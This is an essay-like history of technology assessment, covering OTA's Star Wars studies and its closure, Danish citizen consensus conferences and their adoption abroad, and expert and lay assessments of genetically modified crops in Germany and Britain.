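The full assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, followed in September 1985. Its panel included both Carter and Frederick Seitz, who had signed a letter criticising Carter's paper. While the work was under way, Warner complained that opponents of SDI on the panel outnumbered sympathisers by about four to one. The assessment was meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate, and it set out each side's case at length. Supporters argued, among other things, that defences might become cheaper than the missiles needed to overcome them, which would give the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. Opponents feared that a partial defence would tempt its owner to strike first, because it would work best against retaliation already weakened by that strike.

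Both sides agreed that the United States should choose whatever policy would most reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that it should do some research on missile defence. They disagreed about how likely the research was to produce something worth deploying, and therefore about how vigorously to pursue it.

OTA did judge some of the disputed questions. It found, as Carter had, that assured survival of the population looked impossible if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it, and noted that the administration now seemed to agree. Supporters of defence could point to its finding that the technology was "reasonably well in hand" for a system that would make hardened targets, such as missile silos, much more expensive to attack. OTA said it was impossible to tell how effective an affordable system could be overall without much more research.

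Congress then passed a law ordering a third study, in secret and public versions, and asked specifically about survivability and software. By then the SDI Organization, which ran the programme, had proposed a first phase of armed satellites and ground-based rockets, so OTA finally had a definite design to assess. OTA's *SDI* (1988) estimated that the first phase might be ready between 1995 and 2000 on optimistic assumptions, and that it might then stop anything from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them.

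The finding on software attracted the most attention. The system's computers would have to track missiles, choose targets and fire the weapons. Large programs of this sort, such as those that run the long-distance telephone network, become dependable only after long use, as engineers find and correct faults. A missile defence would get its first real use in a nuclear war. OTA therefore saw a "significant probability" that this first use would end in catastrophic failure, which it defined as the loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance.

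SDI officials replied that they could manage the software problems and test the system adequately. They pointed out that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence system without testing either completely. OTA printed this answer directly after its finding, but did not think the precedents were close enough, because a full missile defence would differ significantly from Aegis and probably be more complex than any existing system.

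OTA gave no figure for the probability and said only that it was large enough to take seriously. This allowed others to strengthen the claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* said the system would "likely" fail. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed the software argument among the critics' incorrect assertions. A probability range would have been hard to justify, but it would have given both sides a more definite claim to dispute.

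### What secrecy kept out of the public version

Congress received the secret version of the report at the end of August 1987, and the public version came out in May 1988. SDI staff helped OTA revise the entire text, and both agreed that none of the revised text needed to be secret. The Pentagon still withheld the last three chapters, which covered Soviet countermeasures and attacks on the satellites. OTA published those chapters' tables of contents and summarised their conclusions. It complained that the Pentagon's position kept nothing from potential enemies and "stifles rational public debate".

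The missing chapters mattered because OTA and SDI officials disagreed about their subject, survivability. OTA thought Soviet nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles would seriously threaten the first phase, while SDI officials said protective measures could deal with them. Outsiders could judge the reasoning about software for themselves, but they had to decide whom to trust on survivability.

OTA also had to rely on other agencies for information about the Soviet side. The CIA memo *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* records a two-hour briefing for OTA staff on Soviet missile defences and beam weapons, and on the gaps in the intelligence about them.

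Secrecy had hindered analysis much less in 1984, when the designs were vague. As the designs became more definite, OTA could say more about them, but more of the relevant evidence was classified.

### What the two sides came to accept

In 1988 Peter Sharfman, who had managed OTA's work on the subject, claimed that Carter's findings had become "the conventional wisdom" and that even the SDI Organization would agree with them. He was defending his own programme, but the claim has some support, since SDI officials told OTA that neither they nor Reagan had ever aimed for a leakproof shield.

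So the rival parties did accept the central finding, though the officials said they had never believed otherwise. OTA's influence on this is less clear. In 1984 Carter described his conclusion as the apparent consensus among informed specialists, and the Pentagon's experts may have needed no persuading. OTA probably did more to publicize an existing agreement than to create one.

People stopped arguing for a perfect shield but still disagreed about whether a partial one would be worth its cost and risks. In 1988, OTA described three views of the same technical problems. SDI officials thought enough time and money would overcome them. Others thought the problems might last for decades but that the research would still be useful. A third group considered the programme's goals implausible. OTA left readers to decide how much optimism the evidence justified.

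More technical work could have helped with some of the dispute, but other parts were about whether the Soviet Union would respond by giving up missiles that no longer worked or by building more of them. OTA considered the argument for cooperation logically compelling, but pointed out that nobody could be sure the Soviet leaders would agree.

### Use, and the case against the office

The SDI Organization's plans required much more money than Congress had provided in the programme's first four years. OTA's reports gave members of Congress reasons for caution, but many members also worried about cost and arms control, so the reports' influence is difficult to isolate.

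In a 1995 article preserved in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, the engineering professor Granger Morgan wrote that OTA limited the range of political debate by showing what was scientifically feasible, and that opponents often cited the same report. One newspaper credited OTA with pointing out, during the debate over health care reform, that nobody knew how the proposals would affect long-term costs. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interviewee recalls that congressional staff read the reports more than members did, and that OTA's one-page versions were known as "Senator-sized summaries". OTA clearly informed decisions, but citation by both sides does not show that a report changed one, and it is much harder to name a decision that would have gone the other way without OTA.

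The most common complaint was that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, said that its studies had sometimes appeared after Congress had written the legislation. Roger Herdman, the last director, admitted this but said staff would give interim reports or testify before a study was finished. The missile defence case suggests that working faster could make OTA's work harder to defend. Carter's paper was ready for the hearing because it had skipped the full procedure, which left OTA with less to point to when the Pentagon attacked the paper.

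The journalist Donald Lambro claimed in 1980 that OTA favoured the causes of Kennedy and other liberals and that its work was "frequently shoddy". The history website Bunk counters with a 1977 review by Congress's auditors, who found that OTA had made significant contributions. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, thought OTA did good work on technology but sometimes strayed into social policy. The evenly divided board and the 1991 verdict are better evidence of OTA's fairness than its own assurances. Warner nevertheless proposed some sensible remedies, such as printing the comments of the government agency concerned and letting panel members publish dissents. OTA partly adopted the first in 1988 when it included the SDI officials' replies.

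Cost was a weak objection to the office. Half a million dollars is a lot for a report, but the whole office accounted for about 1 per cent of the $2 billion that Congress spent on itself.

Opponents also said that OTA duplicated other bodies, including the Congressional Research Service, the National Academy of Sciences and Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, which has since taken up technology assessment. Mosher had answered this in 1972 by saying that the auditors examined programmes after the fact, while OTA would look ahead. Lester Jayson, then head of the research service, told Congress that his staff could take on the work and save some overheads. He also conceded that the service had never had to defend a controversial assessment in public, which was clearly a significant limitation after 1984.

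The complaint that few members used OTA is harder to answer. An ordinary member could not request an assessment. This rule kept requests manageable and helped protect quality, but it also meant that most members had little direct contact with the office.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both houses in November 1994, the House for the first time in forty years, and promised to shrink the government. They started with Congress's own budget. The House cut OTA from its spending bill, then restored it in a smaller form inside the Library of Congress after a campaign by Amo Houghton, a Republican. The Librarian of Congress lobbied against the move because it might have cost his institution money. A Senate committee voted 13 to 11 for closure, with several Democrats who supported OTA absent and without proxy votes. In the final negotiations between the two houses, a Republican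 who had promised to save the office left just before the vote, which ended in a tie. Under the rules, a tie meant closure. OTA shut on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the act that created it, and in 2026 members were preparing a bill to bring it back.

The votes were so close that almost any of the proposed causes could have made the difference. Budget cutting explains the timing, but not why OTA closed when the larger research and audit agencies survived, or why Congress gave up an entire office for so small a saving.

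The main arguments for closing OTA were older than the "political grudge" that Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) blames for the closure. In the 1972 debate H. R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, called the proposed office "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the auditors could not do the work. Missile defence had left some ill feeling, and Stevens had warned in March 1984 that by taking on such partisan subjects Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. But Stevens regretted the closure, and a Republican led the effort to save the office.

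Goldman thinks that OTA closed for lack of demand. In Cash and colleagues' terms, it had credibility and legitimacy but never salience. This is too strong for the committees, which kept the office busy for two decades, but it fits the rest of Congress much better. Bruce Bimber, who wrote the main scholarly study of the office, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, likewise observed that OTA's role was less formal and less firmly established than those of its sister agencies. When the committee chairs changed in 1995, many of the people who had asked for OTA's reports lost their power, and their replacements hardly knew the office.

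Lack of demand seems the best explanation of why so few people fought for OTA. The budget drive seems to have been the occasion for closing it, and the old hostility a smaller influence. Gibbons, by then President Clinton's science adviser, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." OTA took requests only from committee leaders and declined to say which policy was best. This neutrality had helped it win the trust of both parties, but gave most members no particular reason to defend it.

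## Danish consensus conferences and their spread, from 1987

The Danish parliament set up a technology assessment body, the Danish Board of Technology, in 1986. The Board had to inform public debate as well as parliament, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* compiled for EPTA, the network of European parliamentary assessment offices. In 1987 the Board held its first consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay citizens questioned experts in public and wrote a joint report.

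The Board adapted the format from the American medical panels. Hendriks (2005) explains in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* that the Board centred the procedure on lay people to help policymakers understand the social setting a new technology would enter and to start an informed public debate.

### From recruitment to the report

According to Marris and Joly's *Between Consensus and Citizens* (1999), the Board allows about a year to organise a conference. A management committee defines the subject, oversees recruitment and lists experts the panel might question. The Board advertises in the press for volunteers and chooses 12 to 16 of them for the panel, taking their social mix into account. It looks for people who care about the subject but are not politically involved in it.

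The panel meets for two preparatory weekends. Its members read briefing material, often written by a science journalist, and hear introductory talks. By the end of the second weekend they have written their questions and chosen their experts from the committee's list. On the third weekend the experts spend two days answering the questions in front of journalists and interested parties, and the panel cross-examines them. The panel then withdraws for about 24 hours to write its report, which goes to the press and to parliament, though parliament has no duty to follow it.

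A lay panel needs a final check for factual errors even more than the Danish medical panels did, since its members are less likely to notice a wrong figure. The check has to be limited to facts, because otherwise experts could rewrite the report by calling any conclusion they disliked an error.

"Consensus" means the widest agreement that the panel can reach by talking. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the format, distinguishes this from a majority vote or a negotiation. The Board's guidelines, which Marris and Joly quote, allow minority opinions only where the discussion reveals "very wide differences of opinion". Panels still publish some dissent. In 1998 a French panel wrote that "part of the panel" favoured a moratorium on genetically modified crops until the government met certain conditions, but that phrase doesn't show how many members agreed.

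### What parliament did with the reports

The 1987 conference covered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards the Danish parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology under a research programme. A 1989 conference considered irradiating food to preserve it, and parliament then adopted a policy against it, except for dry spices. In 1992 a panel on genetically engineered animals called it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets, but ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment. The Context Institute credits that panel with influencing later legislation.

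These are the best candidates for direct influence, and all three come from the Board's early years. The timing alone proves little, because campaigning organisations had already started a public debate about gene technology before the 1987 conference, and members of parliament might have voted the same way without the conference. In *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, Horst and Irwin (2010) find it very hard to name recommendations that went straight into Danish policy, although they quote the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who wrote that consensus conferences had "directly influenced parliamentary decisions".

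In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), Simon Joss studied the people the conferences were supposed to reach. He surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and reported a representative opinion poll on whether the public knew about the conferences. He concluded that lay participation can help elected institutions assess technology but cannot replace their own assessment, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate.

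His design suits the Board's two aims because it covers both parliament and the public. But politicians' accounts of what influenced them are weak evidence of how they would otherwise have voted, and people can hear of a conference without learning anything from it. His point about civil society fits the 1987 case well, since organised groups had made gene technology a public issue before the panel met.

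### Economists before a lay panel, 2003

In May 2003 the Board held a four-day conference on environmental economics, which puts money values on environmental gains and losses so that officials can compare them with costs. For *Experts on public trial* (2007), Blok attended the conference, studied its documents and interviewed its coordinator.

The subject was already political because a right-of-centre government had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute that relied heavily on cost–benefit analysis. Its director, Bjørn Lomborg, was a statistician whom many environmentalists regarded as an opponent. The Board asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses because it did not want a contest for and against it. In its briefing material, the Board assumed that the method would become more influential, which probably made outright rejection look unrealistic.

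Nine of the 19 experts were economists. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, an environmental sociologist and a representative of a nature conservation group. The most revealing argument was about the discount rate, the annual rate at which an analysis reduces the value of future benefits. A benefit worth 1,000 kroner in fifty years counts as about 228 kroner today at a rate of 3 per cent, and about 54 kroner at 6 per cent. The sociologist proposed a rate of zero, which would have made the economists' calculations over time pointless. This drew them into a debate that showed how much they disagreed.

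The panel accepted the method as a useful tool, provided that analysts always stated their uncertainties in public, worked with other disciplines and left the ethical choices to politicians. It also reported that economists "seem to disagree amongst themselves" about the discount rate and about when to apply the method.

Parliament's environmental policy group never discussed the report. The coordinator told Blok that this was unusual and disappointing. Blok suggests that the government had already committed to the method, in which case the panel's answer came too late to be useful.

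### Why the copies had a different standing

In *Local steps in an international career* (2006), Seifert lists 23 of these conferences held in Denmark by 2005 and 33 in other countries. About 22 per cent of the Danish ones dealt with biotechnology, compared with 58 per cent of those abroad. Seifert connects the spread of the format with public conflict over genetically modified food. Marris and Joly likewise think many governments turned to it to get out of a dispute that their usual procedures had failed to settle. In 1987, when the Danish conferences began, commercial genetically modified crops were still years away and many choices were open, but by the late 1990s the products were on sale.

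In June 1996 France was the only European Union member state to vote for a genetically modified maize. In February 1997 it allowed the maize to be sold but banned growing it in France. A new government lifted that ban in November 1997 and, in the same press release, announced a public debate based on the Danish model. A group of environmental, farming and consumer organisations said the decision had already been made and the public was being consulted only to make it acceptable.

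The parliamentary office that ran the conference, which was modelled on OTA, followed most of the Danish rules closely. But it put no interested parties on the steering committee and held no hearing for them. It had a marketing agency recruit the panel because the organisers feared that press advertisements would attract "submarines", people planted by pressure groups. The organisers also planned at first to keep the committee members' names secret. These precautions, meant to protect the panel's impartiality, convinced several environmental groups that they were being shut out, and they refused to take part.

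Denmark and France also had different ideas about the role of citizens. Horst and Irwin trace the Danish idea to the nineteenth-century priest and politician N. F. S. Grundtvig, who wanted ordinary people to work out the common good through discussion. On this view, experts are partial because each is loyal to a specialism, and lay people are better placed to judge for society as a whole. The French parliamentary office considered elected representatives the only people entitled to advise the government, and repeatedly pointed out that the panel did not represent the population. Organisers and critics in France agreed that the name "consensus conference" suggested manipulation, so they called the event a "citizens' conference" instead.

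Austria was less receptive to both ideas. Seifert describes a country where civil servants prepared laws in private and employers and unions settled their differences behind closed doors. The public usually intervened by protesting, and protests had stopped a nuclear power plant and a hydroelectric dam. Austria held its first nationwide Danish-style conference in 2003, on genetic data, and Seifert's conclusions about it are ambivalent.

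Swiss organisers considered genetic modification too sensitive for a first trial, so they held their 1998 conference on electricity instead. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares that conference with the French one and finds that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on the organisers' initial framing of the issue.

Nielsen, Lassen and Sandøe (2007), in *Democracy at its best?*, compared conferences on genetically modified organisms in France, Norway and Denmark. They object to evaluations that assume every country has the same goals for these conferences. This is a fair objection to ranking the three countries' conferences by a single measure of success. It matters less when asking whether people arguing about maize had an agreed set of facts afterwards, since that question is the same in all three countries.

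### Did panels on the same subject agree?

According to Marris and Joly, panels on genetically modified food typically accepted it with conditions, although industry in France had feared outright rejection and some campaigners had hoped for it. Panels tend to say little about whether a particular product is good or bad, and much more about who should regulate it and how.

The French panel heard 27 experts and then wrote for 20 hours. It asked for clear labels, separation of modified and ordinary crops throughout the food chain, new liability laws, and more public research on ecological risks. It also wanted developers to stop using antibiotic resistance genes as markers in modified plants.

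The similarity between panels is some evidence that informed citizens in different countries want similar safeguards, but the format may also encourage similar answers. Fifteen strangers who have to finish a joint text overnight will find it easier to agree on conditions than on a ban, and the 2003 panel also set conditions when it assessed a method of economic analysis. However, the French demands were much more specific than the timid report in the road-salt example, and the 1992 panel's answer about pets shows that a panel can refuse something outright.

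*Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares conferences on food biotechnology held in Denmark, Canada and Australia. All three took place in March 1999, which made them unusually well suited to comparison. Blok cites the study as evidence that the format works well in different countries. The French case suggests that, even so, the reports may not carry the same weight everywhere.

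### Objections to the format

French campaigners complained that 15 people could not represent the country, and many wanted a referendum. A panel that small is almost worthless as a measure of opinion. Even if organisers drew 15 people at random from an evenly divided public, the result could easily be off by 25 percentage points either way, and people who answer advertisements are not a random sample. Defenders of the format can reply that the panel is there to ask questions and give reasons, which do not depend on its size. That defence holds as long as nobody presents the panel's report as public opinion. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament who led the French inquiry, came close to doing so when he stressed that he had consulted "ordinary French people".

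The organisers' choice of experts is a more serious problem. In 2003 some of the sociologist's arguments reappeared almost word for word in the citizens' statement, so different experts might well have led to a different report. Blok notes that the experts included no self-declared ecological economists, who would have attacked the method from within economics. In France the organisers chose experts from among people Le Déaut had already interviewed. The French panel made no recommendation on patents, which were central to the debate in many other countries but not yet in France.

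Panels do, however, act independently. The French panel interrupted its teachers and made experts return to questions they had avoided, and the British panel of 1994 sent even its own facilitator out of the room while it wrote its report. This is good evidence that organisers cannot easily dictate a conclusion. But if nobody invites an expert who holds another view, the panel may never learn that the view exists. Letting the rival parties examine the list of experts, as the science court's designers proposed for judges, would do more to prevent this. The Danish practice of hearing interested parties in advance is a partial safeguard.

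Some critics object to seeking consensus at all. Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, whom Horst and Irwin quote, ask why a consensus should serve policymakers better than an account of where people disagree. The Danish rule on minority opinions only partly meets this objection, because it sets a high bar for recording them. Outsiders also cannot easily check how much pressure panel members feel to agree. Blok had no access to the 2003 panel's private discussions, and no records of them exist. A panel could reduce the problem by printing how many members support each recommendation, though this would make the report look more like a vote.

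Finally, several critics argue that the procedure treats experts as the source of facts and citizens as a source of feelings. At the 1995 conference on gene therapy, experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments, an answer based on Danish patent practice. Lay people are unlikely to notice what such an answer leaves out, like the rules in other countries. In 2003 the panel separated its scientific questions from those on "ethics and culture", so economists mostly answered the technical questions and did not have to answer the moral ones. The economists' most effective critics were the sociologist and a natural scientist, who both knew enough economics to challenge the technical answers. A lay panel can therefore question experts, but it needs at least one other expert to show it which answers to challenge.

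### Agreement on the panel and agreement among experts

A joint report shows that the lay people who wrote it agreed. The experts who testified did not have to accept it, and the procedure has no stage where they try to settle their differences. In Mazur's exchange of letters about power lines, by contrast, the opposing scientists had to answer each other's claims.

The rival parties in France did not accept the report as a common starting point. Opponents of modified crops often quoted the sentence about a moratorium without the conditions that came before it. Biotechnology companies were relieved that the panel had not taken a harder line, and civil servants felt that it had backed the government. Most of the report consisted of recommendations, so it contained few findings for them to accept.

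There is little sign that the range of factual claims narrowed. Blok borrows the term "expert dissent conferences" for these events. It fits the 2003 conference well, because the public learned that economists disagreed about the discount rate, and the economists went on disagreeing. That was still better than a briefing that hid the dispute. Marris and Joly believe that the experts and politicians in France learned more than the citizens did and had their own views more seriously challenged. An official evaluation might have tested this, but the parliamentary office refused to commission one.

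Decision-makers used some of the reports, most plausibly in Denmark in the late 1980s. In France, the government announced its policy five weeks after the panel reported. It authorised two more lines of modified maize, imposed a two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape that might cross with other species, and promised better labelling. It did not grant the panel's request on antibiotic resistance genes. The policy was essentially the one the government had announced the previous November, and Marris and Joly conclude that the conference gave the policy added legitimacy. Ordinary people in their focus groups had hardly heard of the conference. When told about it, they took the fact that they hadn't heard of it as a sign that nobody had sincerely wanted a debate.

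A lay panel seems better at identifying what a baseline should cover than at producing one. The French panel emphasized the question of who pays if a crop causes harm years later, which experts had largely neglected in their debate. Scientists could then have tried, in a separate exercise, to agree on how likely such harm was.

### The Board loses its place in law

A 1995 law had made the Board a permanent public institution. Members of parliament could not sit on its governing body, whereas legislators sat on OTA's. The governing body chose the Board's subjects, although parliament and the government could suggest some. The law also favoured methods that involved the public directly.

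The Board first came close to closure in 2002. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the new prime minister, had used a New Year's speech to attack a "tyranny of experts" that he said threatened free popular debate, and his government put the Board on a list of bodies to abolish. Horst and Irwin point out that this was odd, since the Board had spent years putting citizens in charge of experts. The government, which was hostile to advisory bodies, apparently counted specialists in citizen participation as experts too. The Board survived with less money. When Horst and Irwin wrote, it had last held a consensus conference in 2005, as part of a European project, and had no plans for another.

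On 15 November 2011, the government and the opposition parties agreed to add 300 million kroner to the research reserve for 2012 and to fund part of the increase by ending the Board's grant. The research ministry's draft repeal bill, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2011), put the saving at about 10 million kroner a year, or roughly 3 per cent of the increase. Three days after the deal, the heads of Europe's other parliamentary assessment offices expressed their surprise in an open letter to the Danish parliament and credited the Board with a leading role in the field (EPTA, 2011).

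Parliament's research committee recommended the repeal without changes in April 2012. Its report, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), praised the Board's independence and impartiality and welcomed a plan to continue it as a private foundation. The committee looked forward to working with the foundation, provided this did not commit parliament to any particular expense.

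As with OTA, the saving was too small to explain much of the decision. EPTA blames "block politics", a widening split between left and right that made members of parliament less interested in independent assessments, and notes that they had been requesting far fewer hearings. This fits the committee's report, in which every party praised the Board but none would fund it. The foundation took over on 20 June 2012. It relied on commissioned projects for income and expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner a year, slightly less than the lost grant.

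## Three attempts to settle the facts about genetically modified crops, 1991 to 2004

The Danish consensus conferences did not settle disagreements among experts. From February 1991 to June 1993, the Berlin Social Science Center (WZB) tried to settle some of them. It brought companies, environmental groups, regulators and scientists together to argue about genetically modified (GM) crops and work out which factual claims the evidence supported. Britain convened a lay panel on the same technology in 1994. In 2003 it held a national debate and a scientific review, and published the main results of a large set of field trials.

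Much of the dispute in both countries was about crops that tolerate herbicides. Nonselective herbicides such as glyphosate kill nearly every plant, so farmers could not normally spray them on a growing crop. A crop with an added resistance gene survives while the weeds around it die. According to Gill (1993), *Partizipative Technikfolgenabschätzung*, the companies promised milder herbicides and less spraying, while environmental groups expected more spraying, ecological damage from the plants themselves, and farmers even more dependent on the chemical industry.

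### The Berlin round table

The sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele led the Berlin assessment with the geneticist Alfred Pühler and the ecologist Herbert Sukopp. The federal research ministry paid for it, and Gill puts the cost at about 1.6 million Deutschmarks (DM). Most of what follows about its design comes from the organisers' own account, *Transgenic Herbicide-Resistant Crops* (van den Daele, Pühler and Sukopp, 1997).

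Of the 48 people at the first conference, 20 came from research institutions, 11 from environmental and consumer groups and their allies, 10 from industry and 7 from government agencies. Attendance had grown to 60 by the last conference. Companies had hesitated to join because they feared a public scolding, and environmental groups had hesitated because they feared that taking part would weaken their protests and make the technology look legitimate.

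The organisers commissioned 18 expert reports and asked someone from the other side to write a commentary on each. They gave the main report on risk to the Öko-Institut in Freiburg, the most outspoken German critic of genetic engineering, so that the assessment would include the strongest objections. Few earlier attempts had done as much to pay for the opposing case. Scientists from the environmental groups and their institutes received DM 124,000 of the DM 405,000 in fees, or about 30 per cent. The share rises to about 45 per cent if it includes the university scientists whom WZB staff classed as critics.

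The assessment was run by a coordinating committee of the three organisers and one person each from the regulators, the environmental and consumer groups, and industry. In practice, any member could veto a decision. The committee's most important decision was about scope. The environmental groups wanted to start from the problem of weeds and compare every way of controlling them, including organic farming. The organisers wanted to start from the new crops and ask what would follow from growing them. The organisers prevailed but added a report on weed control without chemicals.

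They argued that the wider study would have at least doubled the work without making any of their own questions unnecessary. This is true, but the choice of comparison also affected what counted as a benefit. A small cut in herbicide use is an improvement when compared with intensive farming, but not when compared with farming without herbicides. Barry Casper's objection about the choice of questions for a science court applies here too.

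### How the organisers turned arguments into findings

The experts argued at two conferences and three shorter meetings, but they rarely said that they had agreed on anything. So WZB staff wrote out each major dispute as a numbered sequence of claims and replies, and the organisers drafted a conclusion from each sequence. Participants who rejected a conclusion had to say which step was wrong and why.

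One of these sequences ran to 32 steps. The Öko-Institut claimed that inserting a foreign gene disturbs the plant's other genes in a way not found in nature, so GM plants might produce unexpected toxins more often. Geneticists replied that plants already contain transposons, stretches of DNA that move within the genome and disturb the genes around them. The institute listed several differences between transposons and inserted genes, but the organisers judged only two relevant to the disturbance: transposons can move out again, and the plant supposedly controls where they land.

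The geneticists argued that transposons are more disruptive when they move out, because they can cause changes both where they leave and where they land. To support its claims about where transposons land, the institute cited a 1991 article by the biologist Nina Fedoroff. Its opponents said that Fedoroff had written about how often transposons move, not where they land. The organisers offered to ask Fedoroff, but the institute did not accept. The critics still present at the final conference accepted that the two kinds of disturbance were comparable, "as far as we know today".

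This resembled Mazur's exchange of letters about power lines but was much larger, with about three people working full time to keep track of the argument. It turned a vague fear about unnatural plants into a claim about where inserted genes land in the genome, which a biologist could check.

The participants also agreed that conventional breeding had produced unexpected hazards, such as potatoes with toxic levels of natural compounds, and the organisers found no evidence that gene transfer caused different kinds of side effects. They concluded that a resistance gene would give a plant no advantage where nobody sprayed the herbicide, so these crops were unlikely to invade natural habitats. Calculations suggested that herbicide use could fall by up to 30 per cent for sugar beet but would not fall for cereals. The critics rejected the comparison between the new herbicides and the old ones, though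 they did not dispute in principle that the new ones were no worse for the environment.

The companies also made concessions. After long discussion, their representatives accepted that GM food should be labeled. Supporters of the crops agreed that farmers should not use the same nonselective herbicide year after year, and that hunger was at the time mainly a problem of distribution, which a new crop could not solve alone. Gill, a critic of the whole exercise, concedes that it weakened some of the supporters' claims too much for them to be used again as arguments for the technology.

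### Why the environmental groups left

At the start of the final conference in June 1993, the environmental groups and their research institutes withdrew. They never endorsed the conclusions.

They gave four main reasons: the unpaid work took too much of their time, they could not check so many documents before the conference, the WZB staff had too much influence over the summaries, and companies had applied to plant GM crops outdoors during the talks. Gill describes a stack of draft conclusions about 20 centimetres high, some of which arrived at the last minute. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, quotes an expert from one of the groups who had not imagined "that you could destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people".

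The organisers concede that the complaint about the companies is serious. About a year earlier, participants had learned that one firm was about to apply to field-test GM sugar beet. Most thought this would endanger the assessment, but a veto stopped the committee from taking a formal position. The firm agreed to wait until after the final conference, which the organisers then postponed by six months. Gill adds that another firm, Ciba-Geigy, had said at the start that it would do without herbicide-resistant crops, and that participants learned from a press release that it was developing resistant soybeans. The organisers reply that no company would join an assessment that obliged it to stop work for years. They also point out that the groups had given the press their own version of the findings before the discussions ended.

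Van den Daele offered a less flattering explanation. Gill (1996), in *Wider die technokratische Engführung der Risikodebatte*, quotes his suggestion that the groups found it hard to admit in public that arguments about risk, which they had long used successfully, had lost their political force. In a later interview cited by Levidow, van den Daele said the groups had presented their real quarrel, over social goals and who decides them, as a quarrel about risk.

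Neither main witness was neutral. Gill (1993), in *The Role of Technology Assessment in the Biotechnology Debate in Germany*, describes himself as a social scientist and an activist, and he had presented the objections of the Gene-Ethical Network, a campaign group that dropped out early. Van den Daele was defending his own project. According to Gill, he told the final conference that he was no "political eunuch" and had wanted to talk the groups out of their senseless resistance. If Gill reports this accurately, the groups had good reason to doubt the summaries, since van den Daele helped draft the conclusions.

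The groups' last offer is the best evidence about their motives. They offered to stay if they could write about a fifth of the final report as a dissent, with DM 50,000 to prepare it. The organisers said the money had run out. If the groups had only wanted to escape an embarrassing result, they would hardly have asked to stay and write about it. But the offer also suggests that they expected to lose on the main findings, so van den Daele was probably partly right. The two explanations are compatible, because the groups were losing the argument about special risks in a procedure that had excluded the argument they cared about more.

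Gill later accepted part of the result, agreeing that critics could not show that gene transfer was dangerous in itself. But he objected that the organisers had concentrated on this extreme claim and played down more ordinary risks. Scientists had recently found, for example, that soybeans with a Brazil nut gene could cause reactions in people allergic to the nuts. They knew to test for this because the nut was a known allergen, but they would have no such warning about a gene from an organism that people had never eaten. Gill also thought the organisers treated present knowledge as if it settled the comparison, after admitting that neither side could rule out surprises. *Democratising the Policy Process on the Environmental Release of Genetically Modified Organisms* likewise argues that decisions under such uncertainty need a different process from decisions about known risks.

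So the most important critics did not accept the Berlin findings. Factual claims narrowed in the meetings but much less in public. By van den Daele and colleagues' account, the Öko-Institut kept telling the public that foreign genes and transposons disturb a plant differently, and cited the same article by Fedoroff. Gill saw no link between the assessment and any decision the government had to make. The organisers thought that ordinary expert reports could have documented the same knowledge, and that the procedure was too expensive to become routine. They valued it more for showing the public that experts could defend their claims against informed opponents.

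### A British panel before the controversy, 1994

Britain's first consensus conference met in November 1994, when few Britons were arguing about GM crops. London's Science Museum organised it, and a public research council for biotechnology funded it. According to Levidow, the council was reluctant until the organisers proposed plants as the topic, which it considered "the least contentious" part of the field.

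The Independent reported that the organisers advertised for volunteers and picked 16 at random from the 400 who replied. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* lists a road sweeper, an airline pilot, an A-level student and a retired engineer among them. The organisers followed the Danish procedure. Two members of the steering committee tried to keep "extreme" opponents of biotechnology off the list of experts, but the other members overruled them.

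Durant, an assistant director of the museum, had said beforehand in *Taking tomatoes seriously* what would count as success. He wanted to show two things, neither of which required the experts to agree about anything: that experts who disagreed could have a constructive conversation with lay people, and that decision-makers should take the lay people's conclusions seriously.

The panel concluded that biotechnology "could change the world", but that society would have to adapt its economic and social structures to get the benefits and limit the risks. It considered British regulation among the strictest in the world but thought it could be improved. It also wanted compulsory labels on GM food and opposed any extension of patent rights, disagreeing with the government on both. Panel members had discussed who controlled the technology and set its research priorities. Levidow thinks the final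 text reduced these worries to safety rules and patents, partly because the organisers, unlike their Danish counterparts, allowed no minority opinions.

Each side read the report as supporting its own position. The organisers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support", while a campaign group, the Genetics Forum, reprinted extracts under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel differed from the government. Both readings had some basis in the text, which contained more recommendations than findings. As in France four years later, rival parties quoted a lay report without treating it as common ground. There is no sign that the experts changed their claims.

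Parliament had no decision to make on the subject at the time, so the panel had little chance to influence one. The report's one practical use was in the Environment Ministry, where officials found the panel's support for the existing rules helpful in resisting pressure from industry and other ministries for lighter regulation. This is weak evidence that the panel changed anything, because the officials were using it to defend a policy they already had.

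### Britain's three-part public dialogue, 2003

By the late 1990s, GM crops had become controversial in Britain. The country had just been through the "mad cow" crisis, in which a cattle disease spread to people after officials had assured them that beef was safe. Activists were destroying GM test crops, and some of the public sympathized with them. The European Union had approved a herbicide-tolerant maize in 1998, and the British government had to decide on what terms farmers could grow it.

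In 2001, an advisory commission proposed a wide public debate. The government agreed and divided the work into three parts: a debate called "GM Nation?", a review of the science, and a study of costs and benefits.

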